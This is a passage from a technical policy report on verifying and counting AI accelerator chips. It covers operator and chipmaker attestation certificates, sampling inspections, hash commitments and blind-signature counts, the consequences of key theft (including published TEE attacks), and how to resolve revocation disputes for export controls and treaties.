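The review still clearly answered AWS's question, which was whether its design kept employees away from customers' data. An AWS vice president fairly presented the result as support for those seven claims in Liguori, *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. Wilson's 2026 slides use the idea of outside checking more loosely. They list four items under the heading "Independent Validation of Our Claims", but three are AWS's own: two white papers and its service terms.

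The review includes a rare detail about how Nitro components get their identities. According to Redford and Kuan, AWS protects this process from manufacture onwards. AWS can also return a component to its initial secure state and assign it an identity again, for production or another environment. This helps AWS reuse hardware, but a registry that relied on the assigned identity could list one card twice. A permanent key beneath the assigned identity would solve this problem, but the review doesn't mention one.

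A design review can't replace a count, because its findings would be the same if AWS had one server or a million. To count chips, an inspector has to sample the real fleet. Suppose an operator lists 10,000 GPUs, of which 100 are missing. If the inspector picks 300 entries at random and challenges those GPUs, the chance of picking at least one missing GPU is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The operator must not learn the selection early enough to bring GPUs back from elsewhere, and the inspector has to confirm that the replies come from the right building. The test also can't find GPUs that were never on the list. To find those, the inspector has to choose racks at random and check every GPU in them against the list.

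NCC Group's work for Google went deeper than its work for AWS. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the Google work and read source code for some components. But they worked remotely and relied on Google to explain parts of its internal systems, and their assignment did not include counting TPUs.

### When the operator designs the accelerator

A regulator can check an NVIDIA GPU in an AWS data centre by comparing NVIDIA's records with Amazon's, but for a Trainium chip both records come from Amazon. The Trusted Computing Group concedes that relying on vendors and operators being separate has become more complicated as cloud companies make their own chips. The problem already affects a lot of hardware, including most of Google's AI computing power.

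Google has disclosed the most about its accelerators' identities, but not enough for an outsider to check one. The AMD processor that checks each TPU in the 8tx system must compare the TPU's identity with a reference, and Google hasn't published which authority signs that identity. If the authority is Google's, the AMD chip only confirms that Google vouched for the TPU. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* also found that, according to Google's documentation, customers couldn't yet attach TPUs to its confidential virtual machines, where cloud customers usually collect hardware evidence.

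Amazon and Microsoft have disclosed less. According to Wilson's slides, AWS enforces confidentiality across its AI accelerators "by design", but the slides don't describe an identity for a Trainium chip.

Microsoft's Maia chips may contain Caliptra, but Microsoft hasn't confirmed this. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* presents Caliptra as a block for CPUs, GPUs and accelerators. Whether Maia contains it will soon matter for more of Azure's hardware, since Microsoft is moving to make in-house silicon its main AI engine, according to a TechRadar headline about a newer chip, Maia 300.

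### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Google's decision to sell TPUs could mean that the record again involves a second company. Network World reported in July that Google had started selling them for use on customers' own premises (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Tom's Hardware reported that they were running in Meta's data centres by October (*Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). Oracle plans to offer them on its cloud in 2027 (Hale, 2026, *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*).

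Meta and Oracle could count the TPUs as they arrive, record each one's public key and issue their own certificates. Google would then be vouching for chips that somebody else holds, as NVIDIA does. For this to work, each TPU would need its own key, somewhere to store the owner's certificate, and a root certificate that the buyer could obtain. Google may supply these to its customers privately, but it hasn't published the arrangements, so a regulator couldn't assume they exist.

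Most TPUs stay with Google, and it is harder to find an independent party to certify those. One candidate is an outside verification service. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers of Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service for sharing sensitive data, can now have Intel rather than Google check the attestation. However, if only Google had signed a TPU's certificate, Intel could confirm that the signature was genuine but would have no evidence of its own that the key was in a TPU.

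A large customer could be better placed to check an operator's hardware. InfoQ (2026) describes Apple as tracking every physical component of its Google Cloud fleet without relying on Google's attestation. Apple claims only that it keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware, and hasn't said who inspects a server before it is added. A false entry would stay in the ledger. The fleet's accelerators are also made by NVIDIA, so Apple hasn't had to solve how to check an operator that vouches for its own accelerators.

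The companies that manufacture the chips could help a regulator check an operator's totals. Google designs TPUs but needs a foundry to make the silicon and other contractors to package it. A regulator could compare the number of working chips these companies delivered with the number of TPUs Google had certified. The comparison wouldn't identify individual chips, and discarded or faulty ones would make the count less exact, but it should expose a large batch that Google had left out.

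The most convincing certifier for individual TPUs would be an accredited inspector who went to the data centre, challenged each chip and recorded its public key. The inspector could sign that record regardless of who signed the original certificate. Google could in principle put the same key in two TPUs, but an inspector who challenged both in the same room would notice. Counting chips also requires less trust in Google than using them. Anyone who sends private data to a TPU has to trust that Google hasn't built in a way to leak it, but an inspector who is only checking that the TPU exists doesn't have to send it anything secret.

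### Keeping the fleet private

An operator has good reasons not to publish its records. A complete list of chips, with sites and dates, would show rivals where and how quickly the operator was expanding, and would also be useful to thieves and saboteurs. Even showing permanent identifiers to customers has a drawback, since two customers who compared them could learn that they had used the same GPU.

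O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that badly designed mechanisms could leak trade secrets or give governments a new means of surveillance. They want rules on who may see the information and how they may use it. They also suggest letting a chip's owner show only that it still has a particular chip. A regulator investigating one export licence could then ask about the GPUs on that licence without learning anything about the rest of the fleet.

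The Trusted Computing Group would give customers only a few signals: that the device comes from a trusted vendor, has the expected serial number, and is running the intended software. Customers can check the vendor's certificate authority themselves, but they still depend on the operator's list for the serial number. This version therefore does more to protect the operator's privacy than to help customers check whether the operator is honest.

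An operator could commit itself to a list of its GPUs without publishing the list. Google already publishes hashes of the software that Private AI Compute uses, and a similar method would work for hardware. The operator would hash each GPU's entry, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until a single hash remained, then publish only that hash. When an inspector asked about a GPU, the operator would reveal its entry and the other hashes needed to recalculate the published one, which would be 13 hashes for a list of 8,000 GPUs. Each entry should also include a random number, because otherwise a chipmaker that knew its GPUs' keys might work out which ones were on the list.

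After publishing the hash, the operator couldn't change an entry to suit a later question, but it could still have left a GPU off the list from the start.

A treaty partner might want a total without learning which chips make it up. Private AI Compute contains a technique that could be adapted for this, although Google uses it to hide the identities of people and not of chips. A user's phone first proves that it is genuine to one server, which signs a token without seeing it. The phone later shows the token to another server, and even if the two servers cooperate, they can't match the token to the phone that requested it. The method is called a blind signature. In simplified form, with all the arithmetic done modulo a public number n:

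blinded token = token × rᵉ

server's reply = (blinded token)ᵈ = tokenᵈ × r

signature = server's reply ÷ r = tokenᵈ

Here r is a random number that only the phone has, e is public, and d is the server's private key. The server receives only the blinded token, and anyone can check the final signature using e.

To count GPUs, an independent auditor could take the place of the first server:

1. Each GPU proves its identity to the auditor, using the chipmaker's certificate.
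2. The auditor confirms that this GPU hasn't already had a token this month, and signs one blind.
3. The operator removes the blinding and gives all its tokens to the treaty partner.
4. The treaty partner checks the signatures and counts the tokens.

If 8,000 tokens are valid, 8,000 certified GPUs responded to the auditor that month, and the treaty partner can't tell which ones. The auditor would need a different signing key for each operator and each month, or operators could lend each other tokens to make up a shortfall. The treaty partner would also have to trust the auditor not to issue extra tokens.

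A token count like this works well for proving that an operator has at least as many GPUs as it claims. A treaty that set an upper limit would need proof that the operator has no more than it claims, and an operator could understate its total by keeping some GPUs from responding. To find those GPUs, the treaty partner would need sales records or an inspector who could enter the building and choose a rack to check.

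## What happens when a signing authority fails or revokes a chip

All of these checks rely on signatures, so they can fail if somebody steals a key. A second certificate can be seen as a backup or as another root key for somebody to steal. Which view is right depends on what the thief takes and when, and on how verifiers use the two certificates.

### Four kinds of theft

Suppose a GPU has the chipmaker's certificate in slot 0 and an operator's certificate for its local key in slot 2. A government inspector trusts only the chipmaker's root, and the operator's job scheduler trusts only the operator's. A thief wants another device to pass for a genuine GPU, perhaps to hide that the real one is now in another country.

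| What the thief has | Inspector | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's root key, stolen before enrolment | Accepts counterfeits | Accepts any counterfeit that the operator enrols |
| Chipmaker's root key, stolen after enrolment | Accepts counterfeits | Rejects counterfeits and still accepts enrolled GPUs |
| Operator's root key | Rejects the thief's devices | Accepts the thief's devices |
| GPU's factory secret, extracted before delivery | Accepts the impostor | Rejects the impostor |
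| Factory secret and owner's fuses, extracted after enrolment | Accepts the impostor | Accepts the impostor |

If thieves steal the chipmaker's root key before the operator enrols its GPUs, an operator that relies on the chipmaker's certificate may add its own to a counterfeit, which then passes both checks. To restore trust, the chipmaker must create a new root and every verifier must delete its copy of the old one, because no higher authority can revoke a root. The operator must also check every GPU it has enrolled since the theft against its delivery records, though the date of the theft may be unknown.

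If the theft comes after enrolment, the operator's certificate gives the protection described in the Open Compute Project's draft, so the scheduler can keep using the GPUs it already has. But the inspector has to wait for the chipmaker to set up a new root and issue new certificates for the keys already in its chips. Under Caliptra's default layout, nobody can rewrite slot 0, so verifiers would have to get the new certificates from somewhere other than the chip.

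A registry could get much of this protection from chipmaker certificates alone, without operator certificates, if it had recorded each GPU's permanent public key in a trustworthy list before the theft. A thief with the chipmaker's root key could certify new keys, but none of them would match a GPU on the list. An operator's certificate mainly helps verifiers who can't consult that list.

A thief with the operator's root key could pose as part of the operator's fleet and perhaps receive customers' work. To recover, the operator can create a new root, re-enrol its GPUs using the chipmaker's certificates as a backup, and write the new certificates to slot 2. Verifiers outside the company may take longer to recover. Without a revocation list for Nitro attestation documents, for example, AWS's customers would have to learn of a theft and replace the root themselves.

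If someone extracts a GPU's secret, both authorities' keys are safe and their certificates are still valid. If the thief got only the factory secret, before delivery, and the operator enrolled the real GPU, the local key prevents an impostor from fooling the scheduler but not the inspector. If the thief also read the owner's fuses, the operator might still recover by filling unused fuses with new random bits and enrolling the GPU again in person. The initial key can't be changed, so the chipmaker can only revoke it, which removes the chipmaker identity from the genuine GPU as well as the impostor.

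A registry that uses both certificates has to decide whether a GPU needs one or both. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each authority has a 1% chance of losing its root key in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. If either certificate is enough, a thief needs only one root, and the chance of a successful theft is

1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%.

If the registry requires both certificates, the thief needs both roots, and the chance falls to

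0.01² = 0.01%.

However, genuine GPUs would then fail whenever either authority lost its key, which would happen in about 2% of years. The 0.01% figure is also too optimistic, because a thief who has the chipmaker's root key may be able to get the operator's certificate by getting the operator to enrol a counterfeit.

### Keys taken from server processors

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from server processors made by Intel and AMD. These processors can protect a program or virtual machine from whoever runs the server, and they use the keys to sign reports that let customers confirm the protection is on.

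The WireTap attack, which became public on 30 September 2025, affected SGX on older Intel servers. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, obtaining a key that could sign forged reports took less than $1,000 of hardware and under 45 minutes. Intel's verification library accepted the forgeries.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, achieved a similar result on newer servers, also for under $1,000. They took keys from Intel machines whose attestation status was fully up to date, so a verifier would have had no warning. Intel's announcement about the research, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update. Neither Intel nor AMD intends its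 protections to stop physical attacks like this.

Chuang and colleagues could present the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as if the GPU were in their own, which is their most relevant result for AI chips. They could forge the processor's report that accompanied the GPU's report. The GPU's report was genuine, and they didn't extract a key from the GPU. A registry that relied on the processor's report to link a GPU to a server would correctly conclude that the GPU was real, but could record it in the wrong machine.

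WireTap and TEE.fail both require physical access, but Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. AMD ties its signing keys to firmware versions, much as Google does with Titan, but it derives the keys for every version from the root secret, so anyone who has that secret can forge reports for any version.

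AMD replied in April 2026 that it didn't think any action was necessary, since the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. The attacker also needs full control of the server's software and the ability to change its stored firmware, which would be hard for an outsider to get but which a dishonest operator would already have.

Operator certificates can help protect customers against attacks like these. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the permanent identifier of each of its processors. A key stolen from a processor outside the organisation then fails the check, because the chipmaker's certificate ties it to an identifier the organisation hasn't certified. In tests on Intel processors, the additional check took about five milliseconds. *Mind the Gap* describes another protocol that combines the chip manufacturer's root of trust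 with the data centre operator's.

Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's own machines. A customer who trusts the operator can accept that, but a registry can't if the operator might be selling chips and hiding the sales. The proposal also certifies an identifier, not a key. If a thief had extracted a processor's secret before the organisation bought the processor, the organisation's certificate would also match an impostor using that secret. Resetting the processor on arrival, as Sakurai suggests, would prevent this, as would certifying a local key.

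### Weaknesses in the operators' own hardware

None of these three attacks targeted Titan, Cerberus or Nitro. Google Cloud does consider the risk that someone might tap Titan's wiring to steal a machine's decrypted credential. That theft would be less serious than the theft of a Titan secret, because Google can revoke the credential and issue another.

A lack of published attacks on the operators' chips is weak evidence that they are secure. Shen and Qin could experiment on an AMD processor in a commercially available motherboard, but Titan chips and Nitro cards sit mostly in their operators' own buildings. Cerberus's code is public, but researchers can't easily confirm that Azure's chips run it.

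The chipmaker's system may also depend on a cloud operator's. NVIDIA runs its attestation service in a protected cloud enclave. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists an error for failing to download a Nitro attestation document, which suggests that the enclave is on AWS. If so, a serious failure at AWS could interrupt NVIDIA's checks on GPUs in other companies' data centres. A regulator that ran its own verification software would be less exposed, but would still need NVIDIA's revocation service.

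### When only one authority revokes

Suppose a distributor reports eight GPUs stolen and the chipmaker revokes their certificates, but the GPUs are running in an operator's data centre and the operator's certificates for them are still valid. The operator may have unknowingly bought stolen goods from a reseller, or the distributor may have reported the wrong serial numbers.

NVIDIA advises anyone who finds a revoked certificate in a GPU's chain to stop using the device and get a replacement. But revocation doesn't switch the GPU off. The operator's scheduler checks only the operator's root, so it keeps sending work to the eight GPUs, while a customer who checks them with NVIDIA's service finds that they fail the check. Some verifiers may also detect the revocation late. In a sample reply from NVIDIA's revocation service, the status "good" comes with a next update 24 hours later, so a verifier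 that saved the reply might accept a revoked GPU for another day.

In this example, nobody has copied a key, so the GPUs' signatures still identify them correctly. A registry should accept answers from a stolen GPU because they could help investigators find it. If someone had extracted the GPU's key, the answers might come from an impostor, and the registry shouldn't rely on them. The registry therefore needs to handle revocation for theft differently from revocation for a leaked key. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes a field for the reason a certificate was revoked, which could help a registry distinguish the two cases if NVIDIA made the reasons specific enough.

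The operator may instead revoke its certificate while the chipmaker's stays valid. The two positions are often compatible. Sakurai expects organisations to revoke certificates for machines they sell or retire, and the chipmaker can still truthfully certify that the chip is genuine. The positions conflict if the operator revokes because it believes someone has extracted the key. The operator can act at once, but the chipmaker first has to receive a report and may take time to respond. In the meantime, an inspector who relied on the chipmaker would accept an impostor using that key.

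A certificate can also stop working without anyone revoking it, if a change to one of the key's inputs deactivates it. Whether it can work again depends on what happened:

| What happened | Can the chip still sign with the key? | Can the certificate work again? |
|---|---|---|
| The authority revoked the certificate permanently | Yes | No |
| The authority put the certificate on hold | Yes | Yes, if the authority lifts the hold |
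| Someone changed firmware that the key depends on | No | Yes, if someone restores the old firmware |
| The owner filled more fuses | No | No |

A chip with a deactivated certificate fails verification even if the verifier never checks for revocation, but it may pass again later. If a registry recorded a deactivated certificate as a missing GPU, a firmware update could therefore trigger an investigation.

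*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft by Intel engineers (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), defines a signed statement that a particular Intel server platform belongs to a named owner. The proposal relies mainly on expiry dates to end a statement's validity. Nobody can revoke a single statement, although an issuer can revoke the authority behind a whole batch. The draft recommends short lifetimes, but Intel's tool sets them to five years by default.

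When a platform changes hands, Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset, which gives it a new identifier so that statements about the old owner no longer match. This suits a customer who wants to know who runs a server today. But a smuggler could also reset the platform, and a registry would then need other evidence to connect the new identifier to the old one.

### Who could settle a disagreement

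Both specifications leave verifiers to resolve conflicts. The Open Compute Project's draft names no arbiter. Bronk and colleagues keep the owner's trusted roots and revocation separate from Intel's. If a company signs a statement that names a different company as the owner, the verifier's own policy determines whether that matters. Without an arbiter, each verifier would probably keep following the authority it trusts.

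BIS seems the natural body to decide for American export controls, since it issues the licences and would receive reports of diverted chips under the Chip Security Act. But receiving such reports wouldn't by itself let BIS overrule a chipmaker or an operator, so a law that created a registry should specify who can overrule them. A court could decide who owns a GPU but would need technical experts to judge whether someone had extracted the key.

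Neither party to a treaty would be likely to accept the other's regulator as the judge. The Proof of Cloud Alliance shows how a shared body might work on a small scale. Sakurai describes it as several independent organisations that jointly keep a signed, append-only registry linking processors to physical locations, and that add entries by majority vote. Two rival governments with one vote each would deadlock whenever they disagreed, so a treaty body would need neutral members or a rule for breaking ties.

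Before a ruling, the registry could list both authorities' decisions, with dates and reasons, and mark the GPU as disputed until an inspector had examined it. The GPU should stay in the total throughout, because it can still compute after either authority revokes its certificate. If revoked GPUs didn't count, a country could also get under a treaty limit by having its own operators or chipmakers revoke some.
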